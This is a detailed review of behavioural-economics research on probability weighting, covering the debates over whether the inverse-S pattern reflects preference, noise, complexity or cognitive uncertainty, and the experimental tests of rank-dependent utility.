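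In this model an outcome stands out because of how much it differs from the alternative, while in rank-dependent utility only its rank matters. The model also predicts that people overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. People overestimated the more extreme events more, with a rank correlation of 0.46. They overestimated murders more than a hundredfold and suicides about tenfold, but slightly underestimated headaches. The survey is weak evidence that extremeness causes the overestimation, because murder is also much rarer than a headache, and someone who guesses too close to the middle of the range would overestimate murders as well.

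### Counting wins

People may also choose without weighing outcomes at all. In *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions*, Le Mens, Olschewski and Spektor argue for a frequent-winner effect, in which people compare the options draw by draw and favour whichever comes out ahead more often.

This rule fits the six Israeli problems surprisingly well. A 10% chance of 32 loses to a sure 3 in 90% of comparisons, so someone who counts wins will take the 3 and look as if she underweights the 32. The rule makes the same prediction as underweighting in every problem except the second, which also had the smallest gap. In that problem, each option wins 20% of comparisons and the rest are ties. But more than half of the students finished with one button before trying the other, which makes it hard to compare draws one by one, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

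Le Mens and colleagues showed people series of payoffs from two options. Some payoffs were right-skewed, with many small amounts and a few large ones, and others were left-skewed, with many fairly good amounts and a few very bad ones. People tended to choose the left-skewed option when it paid more in most comparisons. When neither option paid more in most comparisons, people tended to prefer the right-skewed one. Le Mens and colleagues concluded that people like a small chance of a large gain for its own sake.

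Vanunu and Newell (2025), in *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions*, proposed that memory could explain the preference for right-skewed options. In one of their studies, people watched 30 pairs of dividends from two stocks, and each stock paid more in exactly half of the pairs. Vanunu and Newell ranked the pairs by the size of the difference, assuming that people remember large differences best. The right-skewed stock paid more in most of the nine pairs with the largest differences. When more than ten pairs were counted, but not all 30, the left-skewed stock paid more often. People who remember only the few pairs with the largest differences would therefore choose the right-skewed stock even if they had no preference for long shots.

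Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2025), in *Reply to Vanunu and Newell*, answered that the same memory rule fails elsewhere in their data. The rule predicts that people will choose the right-skewed stock even when the left-skewed one wins most comparisons, but in that case people chose the left-skewed one. They had also used two stocks with identical bell-shaped distributions and arranged for one to win 20 of the 30 pairs. The rule predicts a preference for the other stock, but people preferred the winner.

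The reply is convincing about the frequent-winner effect but does not settle why people prefer right-skewed options when wins are balanced. The preference may depend on the task. *The Experience-Experience Gap* reports that people favoured right-skewed options in a task that let them learn the whole distribution of outcomes, but that this preference disappeared or reversed when they had to learn by choosing repeatedly. The analysis was exploratory, but it is consistent with the finding that people who see every ball in an urn behave more like those who read the odds.

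### Reading about a risk and living with it

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap could lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccination. Parents who read about the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure. The experiments did not involve vaccines, but their results imply that the parents will give the seizure more weight than the doctor does, though both may know the statistic.

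A weighting curve estimated from stated probabilities can therefore, at best, predict only the parents' choice. Predicting the doctor's choice requires knowing what she has seen, how recently, and how vividly she remembers it. If one of her patients did have a seizure, she may weight the risk more heavily than the parents do. The same problem arises for a homeowner who has never seen a flood. Any claim that people overweight rare extremes has to specify how they learned about them.

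## Whether confusion and noise produce the pattern

Errors account for some of the flatness in people's answers. Students under time pressure had about twice the insensitivity index of students with unlimited time, and in the Dutch panel a model that allowed for mistakes gave a lower average index than the raw answers. Some economists go further and argue that insensitivity is mainly a mistake people make when a task is hard, and reveals little about how they feel about risk.

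Whether the pattern reflects preference or confusion matters to anyone who gives advice. A homeowner who pays three times the average loss for flood insurance may care a great deal about avoiding ruin, in which case she got what she wanted. But if she paid that much because she couldn't work out what the policy was worth, explaining the numbers would help her. Experiments can help distinguish the two explanations, because a mistake should shrink when the task becomes easier and should also appear in hard tasks that involve no risk.

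### Lotteries with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described each lottery as 100 boxes of money so that the risk could be removed while the difficulty stayed. In one task, 90 boxes hold $25 and 10 hold nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the "mirror" version, the participant gets the contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The two versions look the same on the screen and only the payment rule differs. Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably value the lottery at less than $22.50, but the mirror is worth exactly $22.50 whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

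In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Some valued the lotteries first, and others the mirrors. For each one, they chose between the boxes and a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. Ten of the lotteries offered a gain or a loss of $25 with a probability between 10% and 90%, and the other two mixed gains with losses. Everyone received $6, and one person in five also received the result of a randomly chosen decision.

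Both the lotteries and the mirrors produced the usual fourfold pattern. People overvalued the mirror with 10 full boxes and undervalued the one with 90, and they did the reverse for losses. Across the tasks, deviations from the expected value were 97% as large for mirrors as for lotteries. The median difference between a person's two valuations was zero in every task. People who made larger errors on mirrors also strayed further from the expected value on lotteries (a correlation of 0.68). The correlation was 0.62 when Oprea counted deviations as positive only if they ran in the direction prospect theory predicts. Only 14% of people showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

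In a 2024 article in the *American Economic Review*, Oprea concludes that what economists call probability weighting is largely a set of mistakes, which people make because they find it laborious to work out what a lottery is worth and use a rough shortcut.

Hard sums do not seem to be the cause. With four boxes instead of 100, which makes the arithmetic much easier, the results of 90 other participants were similar. Ability and incentives made more of a difference. In a further experiment, 113 university students had more thorough training and five times the stakes, and the pattern was substantially smaller in both versions. It also shrank more in mirrors than in lotteries:

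| Strength in mirrors relative to lotteries | Fourfold pattern | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 97% | 80% |
| Students with higher stakes | 82% | 54% |

### Who made the mistakes

Before the tasks, Oprea's participants answered training questions about the payment rules. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in early 2025 and found that 75% of the participants had got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts and valued the mirrors at their expected value. Banki and his co-authors think that many people mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Simonsohn summarised the critique on Data Colada, a blog about research methods.

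Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the training questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants got feedback and their error rate dropped sharply during training, so one early mistake is weak evidence that they were still confused later. Oprea also objected to the switch from means to medians. Among participants with no training errors, mean valuations of mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as in the whole sample. Among those with only one or two errors, even the medians showed the pattern for both mirrors and lotteries.

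The debate then turned to whether the median is a fair summary. Oprea had called it a "knife's edge" because a few different answers could shift it. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that Oprea's graph pooled all the tasks, whereas the critics had calculated a median for each task. When Simonsohn drew 150 new samples from the data, most of the mirror medians did not change. Far more answers also lay within a dollar of the median than of the mean.

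Careless answers could explain why the mean and median disagree. Suppose that 30% of people click on a random row of a list from $0 to $25, and everyone else values each mirror correctly. The average valuation of the mirror with 10 full boxes is then 0.7 × $2.50 + 0.3 × $12.50 = $5.50, more than twice its true value. The average for the mirror with 90 full boxes is $19.50, below its true value of $22.50. The median equals the true value in both cases.

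Random clicking would also roughly reproduce the direction of the errors. Oprea reports that about three quarters of the deviations go in the direction prospect theory predicts, even among people who made no training errors. In the eight fourfold tasks, random clicks would deviate in that direction between 75% and 90% of the time, because most of the list lies on that side of the true value.

The correlation across people doesn't settle the question either. Someone who clicks at random on mirrors will probably do so on lotteries, and someone who mistakes mirrors for lotteries is valuing the same thing twice. Either habit would produce the correlation even if careful people didn't misjudge lotteries. Confusion over the instructions can't explain the pattern in lotteries, because people who made no training errors still showed it clearly.

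A simpler check of understanding is whether people value more money above less. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn et al., 2025) reports that 55% of subjects gave 90 boxes of $25 a lower value than 10 boxes of $25. These subjects made most of the errors in mirrors, and the rest gave valuations much closer to the expected value. The 55% figure is strangely high, since random clicking would get the order wrong only about half the time and Oprea's average valuations rise with the number of full boxes. Still, the difference between the two groups supports the critics.

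### Whether prospect theory needs the risk

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people may show the pattern without risk but disputes Oprea's view that this is evidence against prospect theory. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky derived their principles from perception in general, such as how people judge brightness or temperature, and never confined them to risk. They also did not think the resulting choices were rational. In 1979 they wrote that the departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences". On this view, complexity is one reason people weight probabilities as they do, rather than an alternative to probability weighting.

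Some of the disagreement is over the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word for what is truly good for a person, while most economists use it for whatever she chooses. The claim that probability weighting is not a preference is close to what Kahneman and Tversky believed if the word has Oprea's meaning, but it is wrong under the usual meaning, because people do choose this way.

Wakker is right that the rank-dependent formula describes choices whatever causes them, but the cause matters for predicting when the weights will change and for deciding whether a government should respect them. Wakker expects that a better experiment will show the pattern convincingly in mirrors, but notes that George Wu's first attempt, which used clearer instructions, did not.

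### Asking people what each option pays

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested understanding task by task. In their main experiment, 999 online participants chose between a sure amount and a bag of coloured tickets, some of which paid $30. In the risk-free version, every ticket paid the same amount, which participants had to work out from a formula such as 0.8 × $30. The sure amount was a dollar above the bag's average payout in half the choices and a dollar below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time.

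One group, who made all their choices first, took the sure amount in 76% of the risky tasks and 64% of the risk-free ones, so their mistakes looked like risk aversion, as in Oprea's experiment. Other participants had to fill in a table before each choice, giving the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid. They took the sure amount in 74% of the risky tasks, almost the same as the first group, but made mistakes in 11% of the risk-free tasks, compared with 24% in the first group. They made the right risk-free choice 97% of the time when they filled in the table correctly and 65% of the time when they made an error in it.

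This supports the critics of the mirror experiment. Behaviour that looked like risk aversion was strongest among people who didn't realise that the risk was gone, and it faded when the design made the absence of risk obvious, while aversion to real risk stayed. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which direct choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries, so the evidence is mixed.

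The tables also failed to identify about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices in the risk-free tasks, so a correct table doesn't guarantee a sound decision. Bernheim and colleagues studied aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais pattern in which people choose the riskier option more often when the chances of winning under both options are reduced in proportion. They did not estimate a weighting curve, so their results are only indirect evidence about insensitivity.

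### Answers that shrink towards a default

A person can understand a lottery perfectly and still be unsure what it is worth to her. She might value a 25% chance of $15 at $3, but on reflection wonder whether it is worth $2.50 or $3.20. Enke and Graeber named this kind of doubt "cognitive uncertainty" in a 2019 paper of that name, a later version of which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Their theory is that people who doubt their answers move them towards a default.

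The mathematics is that of combining a noisy reading with a prior guess. Let p be the stated probability. Working out what it means for the value of the lottery is difficult, so the person acts as if she had only a noisy impression of it, r = p + error, where the error has variance σ². Before thinking about the lottery, she expects a probability around d, with variance τ². Her best estimate after thinking is

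estimate = k·r + (1 − k)·d, where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If she has no noise, k = 1 and she uses the probability as it stands. The noisier her impression, the lower k is and the closer she stays to d. Averaged over her errors, she treats p as

kp + (1 − k)d

This is the neo-additive line c + s·p with s = k and c = (1 − k)d. Put into the formula for an option's value, it gives

V = k·EU + (1 − k)·[d·u(best) + (1 − d)·u(worst)]

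Sensitivity to probability, k, now measures how clearly a person thinks, and the share of extra weight that goes to the best outcome is the default. For a lottery with two outcomes, Enke and Graeber set the default at 50%, the guess of someone who knows nothing. If k = 0.6, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.26 and a 90% chance gets 0.74.

Choices between two-outcome lotteries cannot separate this account from the one in which the person knows exactly what she wants and gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes, because the two formulas predict the same choices. The account by Chateauneuf and colleagues, in which the person doubts the probabilities, also leads to the same line. To separate the accounts, a researcher has to ask people how sure they are, or change something that should affect their doubts but not their tastes.

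### Raising the doubt on purpose

In Enke and Graeber's main experiment on risk, 700 people valued lotteries with prizes or losses of $15 to $25. After each valuation, they used a slider to give the range in which they were certain the lottery's value to them lay. More than half of these ranges were wider than the $1 steps in the list used for the valuations. People with wider ranges had flatter weighting curves and a stronger fourfold pattern, and the same person's answers were flatter on lotteries they found harder. Enke and Graeber had turned away the 62% of applicants who failed a comprehension question, so basic confusion about the rules is a less likely explanation here than in the mirror experiment.

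They then made the lotteries harder to evaluate. In one version, a lottery with a 10% chance became one whose chance the computer would draw evenly from between 0 and 20%. In another, the chance lay somewhere in that range but remained unknown. Both changes widened the ranges participants stated and flattened the curve. People may have good reasons to value a lottery differently when its probability is unknown, so that treatment alone can't show that doubt about one's own judgement causes the flattening. The version with the drawn chance is more informative because participants know the overall chance is still 10%, but some people may dislike or enjoy a two-stage lottery for its own sake.

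Changing the default is a sharper test. Enke and Graeber rewrote the two-outcome lotteries as lotteries with ten possible states, without changing the chance of any payoff. An ignorant guess about any one state is now 10%, so the whole curve should drop. With k = 0.6, the formula predicts these weights:

| Stated chance | Default of 50% | Default of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
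| 90% | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The curve dropped, and by more for valuations that people were less sure of. Random clicking would not produce this, because the list of sure amounts was the same. Rank-dependent utility would not either, since it depends only on the chance of each payoff. Another possible explanation is that people pay more attention to an outcome when more states lead to it, which could happen even if they were sure of their valuations.

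The theory also fits the bets on very rare events better than the neo-additive line does. People were surer of their valuations when the probability was close to 0 or 1, so k should be higher there. If k is 0.9 for a 1% chance, the weight is 0.06, compared with 0.21 if k stays at 0.6. The resulting curve is steep near impossibility and certainty and has no large jumps.

Enke and Graeber found the same flattening when people judged how likely it was that a ball had come from one bag rather than another. That task has a correct answer and doesn't depend on taste for risk, so the result is good evidence that people shrink probabilities towards the middle for reasons unrelated to risk. It can't show how much of the flatness in lotteries comes from those reasons.

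The doubts people report may not always be about their own judgement. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they lacked confidence in a risky choice, the top reason in half the cases was that the option they had chosen was risky. The top reason implied a possible mistake, such as not having thought hard enough, in only 22% of choices. With a more precise question from Enke's later work, that share rose to 38%. The 2026 *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* disputes this part of the study and includes a comprehension question that separates being sure of one's decision from being sure that the lottery will pay.

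The criticism is weaker against the original slider, on which people reported the range of dollar values a lottery had for them, not how confident they felt after choosing. Someone who knows that a gamble is worth exactly $3 to her can give a narrow range, however risky the gamble is. But people may still have widened the range because the outcome was uncertain, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

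### Errors near the ends of the scale

Noise can produce an inverse-S curve without any default. Oprea credits Pavlo Blavatskyy with showing in 2007 that the fourfold pattern follows if people make random errors but never value a lottery outside the range of its payoffs. Suppose a person's valuations are $5 above or $5 below expected value equally often. A 5% chance of $25 has an expected value of $1.25, so she says $6.25 half the time and would say −$3.75 the other half. Since nobody values a possible gain below zero, she says $0 instead, and her average is $3.13. For a 95% chance, her valuations stop at $25, and the average falls from $23.75 to $21.88. Her average valuations therefore fit an inverse-S curve even though she weights probabilities accurately.

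The explanation fails for typical answers, because trimming the errors changes the average but usually not the median, and the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment overvalued a 5% chance of $100. Shrinkage towards a default does move the median, since it shifts everyone's answers.

In *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions*, Bedi (2025) offers a Bayesian version. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, and the distortion results when people make the best use of noisy information about a quantity with such limits. If someone's impression is 2%, the true figure can be lower by at most two points but higher by much more, so a sensible estimate moves up, away from the boundary. Bedi confirmed the theory's predictions in three preregistered experiments. Like Enke and Graeber's model, the theory treats insensitivity as a reasonable response to limited precision.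 Individual answers are still wrong, but they would be further off on average if people reported their noisy impressions without correction.

### Asking for a probability instead of a price

If answers drift towards the middle of a scale, the choice of scale should affect them. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that the drift should be strong when two options are hard to compare because each has large advantages over the other. Comparison is easy when one option is at least as good in every respect. They measure ease of comparison as the difference in the options' expected utility divided by the distance between their payoff distributions. This ratio equals 1 if one option dominates and is close to 0 if the options are very different but about equally good.

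A 94% chance of $4.75 and a 19% chance of $23.50 both pay about $4.47 on average. With utility equal to money, the ease of comparing them with a sure $3 is 0.80 for the first and 0.23 for the second. People should therefore struggle to place the second gamble in a list of sure amounts. Knowing only that it belongs between $0 and $23.50, they will tend to put it too near the middle and overvalue it.

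This produces the inverse S when people state a sure amount, but the opposite when they state a probability. Suppose that a person has no weighting curve at all and values money at face value, and that her answers move a quarter of the way to the middle of the list. The prize is $18:

| Question | Correct answer | Her answer | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sure amount equals a 10% chance? | $1.80 | $3.60 | a 10% chance has a weight of 0.20 |
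| What sure amount equals a 90% chance? | $16.20 | $14.40 | a 90% chance has a weight of 0.80 |
| What chance equals a sure $1.80? | 10% | 20% | a 20% chance has a weight of 0.10 |
| What chance equals a sure $16.20? | 90% | 80% | an 80% chance has a weight of 0.90 |

A true weighting curve would look the same whichever question the experimenter asked. Shubatt and Yang randomly assigned 302 online participants to state either the sure amount they valued as much as a lottery or the chance of winning that would make a lottery worth as much as a sure amount. The prizes were $9, $18 or $27. The stated sure amounts produced the standard inverse-S curve, while the stated probabilities produced the reverse, with small chances underweighted and large ones overweighted. Other researchers had already found this inconsistency. Shubatt and Yang add a theory that predicts it, along with a matching reversal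 for payments at different dates.

The theory also explains an old puzzle called preference reversal. In another experiment, 151 participants chose directly between options like the two above. Most took the likely small prize, yet on average they set a higher price on the long shot. When they instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each option, they ranked the likely prize higher, as they had in their choices. They were 56% less certain about their prices for long shots than for likely prizes, but slightly more certain about long shots when they answered in probabilities.

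These results are a serious problem for weighting curves estimated from lists of sure amounts, including Tversky and Kahneman's, but they don't show that the whole curve comes from the list. The second stage of Abdellaoui's trade-off experiment also elicited probabilities, and it produced an inverse S with a γ of 0.60, although a pull towards the middle should have produced the opposite. The pull may be weaker when people don't see all the options in one list. Sprenger (2015) and Feldman and Ferraro (2024) had also explained the difference between the two types of question by loss aversion, with the gamble or the sure amount as the reference point, so difficulty is not the only possible explanation.

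Matching probabilities, the basis of the index a, are answers on a probability scale too. Someone who is neutral towards ambiguity but moves a quarter of the way towards 50% would give 0.20 for a 10% event and 0.80 for a 90% event, giving an index of 0.25. Part of the insensitivity attributed to ambiguity may therefore come from difficulty comparing the bet with a known lottery. The scale less easily explains differences between sources, because it is the same whether the bet is on the weather or a stock index. In Henkel's experiment, for example, the index rose with the time to the event even though the known lotteries stayed the same.

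### Direct choices

Confusion may affect how people value lotteries differently from how they choose between them. Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that difficulty makes people's choices between two options less consistent without biasing them towards either option. In data from almost 10,000 choice problems, people who faced the same problem twice switched their choice 16% of the time when the comparison was easy by their measure and nearly 30% of the time when it was hard. A model combining ordinary expected utility with noise that increased with difficulty explained 72% of the variation in choices across the problems, compared with 59% for cumulative prospect theory. The comparison is a little unfair to prospect theory, because Shubatt and Yang paired it with noise that did not depend on how hard the options were to compare.

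If insensitivity came only from valuations, the fourfold pattern should fade when people choose directly. Shubatt and Yang cite two studies that found it does, by Harbaugh and colleagues (2010) and by Bouchouicha and colleagues (2026). Valuations also depend on how people state them. Some of Oprea's participants named a price instead of choosing from a list, and this changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. The change was nearly identical for lotteries and mirrors.

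But the pattern persists in direct choice. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a sure 5. Unbiased noise can pull a majority towards half, but it can't produce a majority for the option people like less. A risk-averse person who maximises expected utility should take the sure 5, so the majority needs another explanation, whether a weighting curve that is steep near zero or some liking for long shots. Wu and Gonzalez's ladders, which showed the weighting curve bending, were also series of direct choices. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that their basic model can't produce the Allais choices, though an extended version replaces expected utility with rank-dependent preferences.

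## Tests of the models against each other

Rank-dependent utility gives the best and worst outcomes extra weight because of their rank. Most of the evidence so far comes from gambles with two outcomes, which are poorly suited to testing this, and a cleaner test needs three. If w(p) is the weight of the best outcome, a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise is worth w(p)·u(x). It is worth the same under separate weighting, a rule in which an outcome's weight depends only on its own probability. Gambles with two non-zero outcomes can distinguish the rules only if the researcher has the right utility function. In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) found that the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's student subjects look rank-dependent under some assumptions about utility and not under others.

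### Moving an outcome through the ranks

One of Bernheim and Sprenger's gambles pays $24 with a 30% chance, $18 with a 30% chance and X with a 40% chance. The experimenter raises the $24 to $29 and looks for the cut k in the $18 that makes the new gamble exactly as good as the old one. A larger k means that the 24 counts for more relative to the 18. For small changes,

k / 5 ≈ (weight of the 24 / weight of the 18) × (marginal utility at 24 / marginal utility at 18)

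The experimenter then changes X. The 24 is the middle outcome when X is 30 and the best when X is 23. The 18 is the worst outcome either way, and the probabilities of the 18 and the 24 stay the same. Any change in k therefore reflects a change in the weight of the 24 due to its rank.

Bernheim and Sprenger measured k, the largest cut in a lottery's lowest payoff that participants would accept in exchange for a fixed increase in its $24 payoff. Under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, the $24 payoff has a weight of w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.16 when it is the middle outcome and w(0.3) = 0.32 when it is the best, so k should nearly double. In the experiment, k averaged $4.34 when $24 was the middle outcome and $4.32 when it was the best. With two other sets of probabilities, k also changed by 3% or less, and the data rule out changes above 7% with 95% confidence. Bernheim and Sprenger's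 own calibration of prospect theory predicted changes of 22% to 46%.

A straight weighting function would produce the same result, because it would give an outcome the same weight at every rank. To check for this, Bernheim and Sprenger kept the ranks fixed and varied the probabilities. If weights were proportional to probabilities, k would be proportional to the chance of the 24 divided by the chance of the 18, but it was not. The answers implied that the weighting function is about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. Rank-dependent utility cannot explain both results, because the first requires the weighting function to be straight over the same range where the second requires it to bend. Bernheim and Sprenger concluded that people distort probabilities but ignore rank.

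### The defence of prospect theory

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied that the participants had used shortcuts instead of consulting their preferences. Each person faced 980 choices, mostly between nearly identical gambles, with a 30% chance of a few extra dollars at stake. Since X was the same in both gambles and always in the same place on the page, people could ignore it, in which case its rank would not affect their choices.

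Earlier work gives some support for this. In 1994, Wakker, Ido Erev and Elke Weber also found no rank dependence with a common outcome. Weber and Britt Kirsner then found rank dependence when they asked for prices instead of choices, which makes the common outcome harder to ignore. Diecidue, Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg also found it in 2007 with larger differences between the payoffs, although some weights in their experiment changed when the ranks had not. Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated the objection and run a smaller experiment with no common outcome, which again showed no effect of rank.

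Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test online with 697 people in seven conditions. They displayed the chances as pictures, had people practise by drawing from each gamble 18 times, and in most conditions asked for only nine answers. In some questions X differed by a dollar between the gambles, so that it no longer cancelled. They also added an X of $3, which makes the 18 the middle outcome and should therefore reduce its weight. This table shows the k that each rule predicts if utility equals money, and the average answer in the condition closest to the original:

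| | X is worst ($3) | X is in the middle ($22) | X is best ($31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to probabilities | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's curve | $10.20 | $3.40 | $1.80 |
| Neo-additive line, c = 0.1 and s = 0.8 | $7.10 | $5.00 | $3.50 |
| Average answer | $4.25 | $4.27 | $4.35 |

Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, objects that a failure to find a difference proves little unless one calculates how large a difference the experiment could have detected. The objection seems weak here because, with all the conditions pooled, the standard error on the percentage change in k is about 3 percentage points, while the curve predicts that k will roughly halve or triple.

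Wakker's point about incentives is stronger. The difference between the gambles is what motivates people, and most of the new conditions multiplied the payoffs by 4 or 16 but left the raise at $5. Only one condition with real payments had a larger raise, of $20. Wakker suspected that rank dependence had appeared there, and k did change by about 15%, roughly two standard errors. But the change was in the wrong direction for the inverse-S curve, because the outcome got less weight when it was the best than when it was the middle one. With seven conditions, one result of this size could also be due to chance.

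A shortcut could still explain why the answers stay flat as X changes. In every condition of the replication, the $24 and $18 outcomes each had a 30% chance, so someone who reasons that a gain of $5 is worth a loss of a little under $5 would give about the average answer whatever X is. Bernheim and Sprenger's original experiment also used unequal chances, but it is the one with the 980 choices. The best reading is that rank has no visible effect when people compare similar gambles outcome by outcome, but it is less clear whether it has one when they value a gamble as a whole.

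### Listing one outcome twice

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has spent decades collecting violations of prospect theory, and the best known involves these gambles:

- **A:** 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12
- **B:** 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12

A dominates B. It has a better chance of paying at least $96 and of paying at least $14, and the same chance of paying at least $90. Yet about 70% of students choose B. Birnbaum then lists the same gambles with four branches each:

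- **A:** 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12
- **B:** 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 5% chance of $12, 5% chance of $12

The chance of every amount is the same as before, but now a large majority chooses A.

Rank-dependent utility can't allow either result. In the four-branch version of A, the two branches that pay $96 get weights of w(0.85) and w(0.90) − w(0.85), which add up to w(0.90), the weight of the single 90% branch. The same cancellation happens wherever a branch is split, so splitting can never change the value. Nor can a dominated gamble have the higher value. Separate weighting does allow both results, because a 5% branch gets a weight of its own and small probabilities get too much. With Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains and utility equal to money, the values are:

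| | A, three branches | B, three branches | A, four branches | B, four branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-dependent utility | 71.9 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| Separate weighting | 71.7 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

Birnbaum prefers a model in which attention is divided among a gamble's branches. Each branch starts with a weight of p^0.7. In a gamble with n branches, 1/(n + 1) of each branch's starting weight then moves to each branch that pays less, which is a quarter when there are three branches. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one. The model values A at 45.8 and B at 63.1 in the three-branch version, and A at 53.1 and B at 51.4 in the four-branch version, which matches the choices.

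In Birnbaum's model, the better outcome of a two-outcome gamble gets a weight of 0.08 at a 5% chance, 0.33 at 50% and 0.59 at 95%. People who choose this way would therefore produce an inverse-S curve in an experiment with certainty equivalents, even though they don't use a cumulative weighting function. But with three equally likely outcomes, the weights are 1/6 for the best, 1/3 for the middle one and 1/2 for the worst, so the middle outcome gets more weight than the best. Experiments by Birnbaum and William McIntosh, and later a study of Ugandan farmers by Steven Humphrey and Arjan Verschoor, found that an outcome's weight falls when it moves out of the middle, the opposite of what the inverse-S curve predicts. Wakker regards these results as more damaging to prospect theory than the flat answers in Bernheim and Sprenger's test.

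The model also fails that test. With Birnbaum's usual parameters, it predicts that k will be $2.50 when X is the worst outcome, $1.60 when X is in the middle and $3.40 when X is the best, but the actual answers hardly changed.

Wakker (2024), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, points out that Bernheim and Sprenger's two findings together amount to a splitting effect, in which an outcome's total weight changes when it is split into two slightly different outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely. The finding on ranks implies that each has the same weight whatever its rank. The finding on probabilities implies that a two-thirds chance of one outcome has a different weight from two separate one-third chances combined. On this reading, the experiment found a real violation of rank-dependent utility, but one already known from work on splitting. Diecidue and colleagues had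 tested for it directly in 2007 and found it in two of six tests.

### A preference for fewer outcomes

Separate weighting predicts that splitting an outcome in two should raise a gamble's value, since two small chances get more weight than one chance of twice the size. Bernheim and Sprenger tested this in a third experiment by taking a gamble with two outcomes and replacing one of them with two amounts, one slightly higher and one slightly lower, each with half the original chance. Rank-dependent utility predicts almost no change in value. The gamble's certainty equivalent dropped sharply, which contradicts both theories. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with many outcomes because such gambles are harder to understand.

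The economist Indira Puri has built a theory on this idea, published in 2025 as *Simplicity and Risk*. The value of an option is its expected utility minus a cost that rises with the number of different outcomes:

V = EU − C(number of outcomes)

This explains the Allais choices without any weighting function. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, the first choice is between a sure 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If utility equals money, the gamble is worth 2,409, but it has three outcomes, so a person takes the sure amount if her cost of going from one outcome to three is more than 9. In the second choice, a 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 825 and a 34% chance of 2,400 is worth 816. Both gambles have two outcomes, so the costs cancel and she chooses the chance of 2,500.

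The theory also violates dominance. If the penalty for a second outcome is more than 50 cents, a person prefers a sure $20 to an even chance of $20 or $21. And the theory can't explain why people pay too much for long shots, because it applies the same penalty to every gamble with two outcomes, whatever the probabilities. In 2022 Drew Fudenberg and Puri therefore studied the two ideas together in *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*.

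Wakker disputes that people dislike extra outcomes in general. In a survey of 17 papers, Wakker counted nine in which people mostly preferred gains listed as more branches, three in which they mostly preferred fewer, and five with no clear tendency. But most of those studies split one amount into identical branches, which leaves the number of different outcomes unchanged. Puri's penalty for extra outcomes would not apply to them, so they are poor evidence against Puri's theory. They do show that people react to how an option is laid out on the page, which a theory based only on amounts and chances cannot describe.

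### Fifty budgets per person

Testing one property at a time can mislead if people's choices are inconsistent in more basic ways. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well each theory fits all of a person's choices. They used a 2014 experiment in which 154 people made 50 choices each. In each choice, a person divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. The first account had a known one-third chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. The prices of the accounts changed from round to round, and a person could avoid ambiguity by holding equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown chances.

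To score a theory, Dembo and colleagues calculate how much they would have to shrink a person's budgets before her choices no longer contradicted it. A score of 0.9 means that she wasted up to 10% of her money by the theory's standards. The method assumes no particular utility curve. One of the theories is

V = ⅓·u(known account) + ⅔·[α·u(smaller unknown account) + (1 − α)·u(larger unknown account)]

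which is Hurwicz's rule applied to the unknown accounts alone. With α = ½, it is expected utility with equal probabilities. The shares of people who scored above 0.9 were:

| Theory | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, each account one third | 28.6% |
| Best-case and worst-case weighting | 39.6% |
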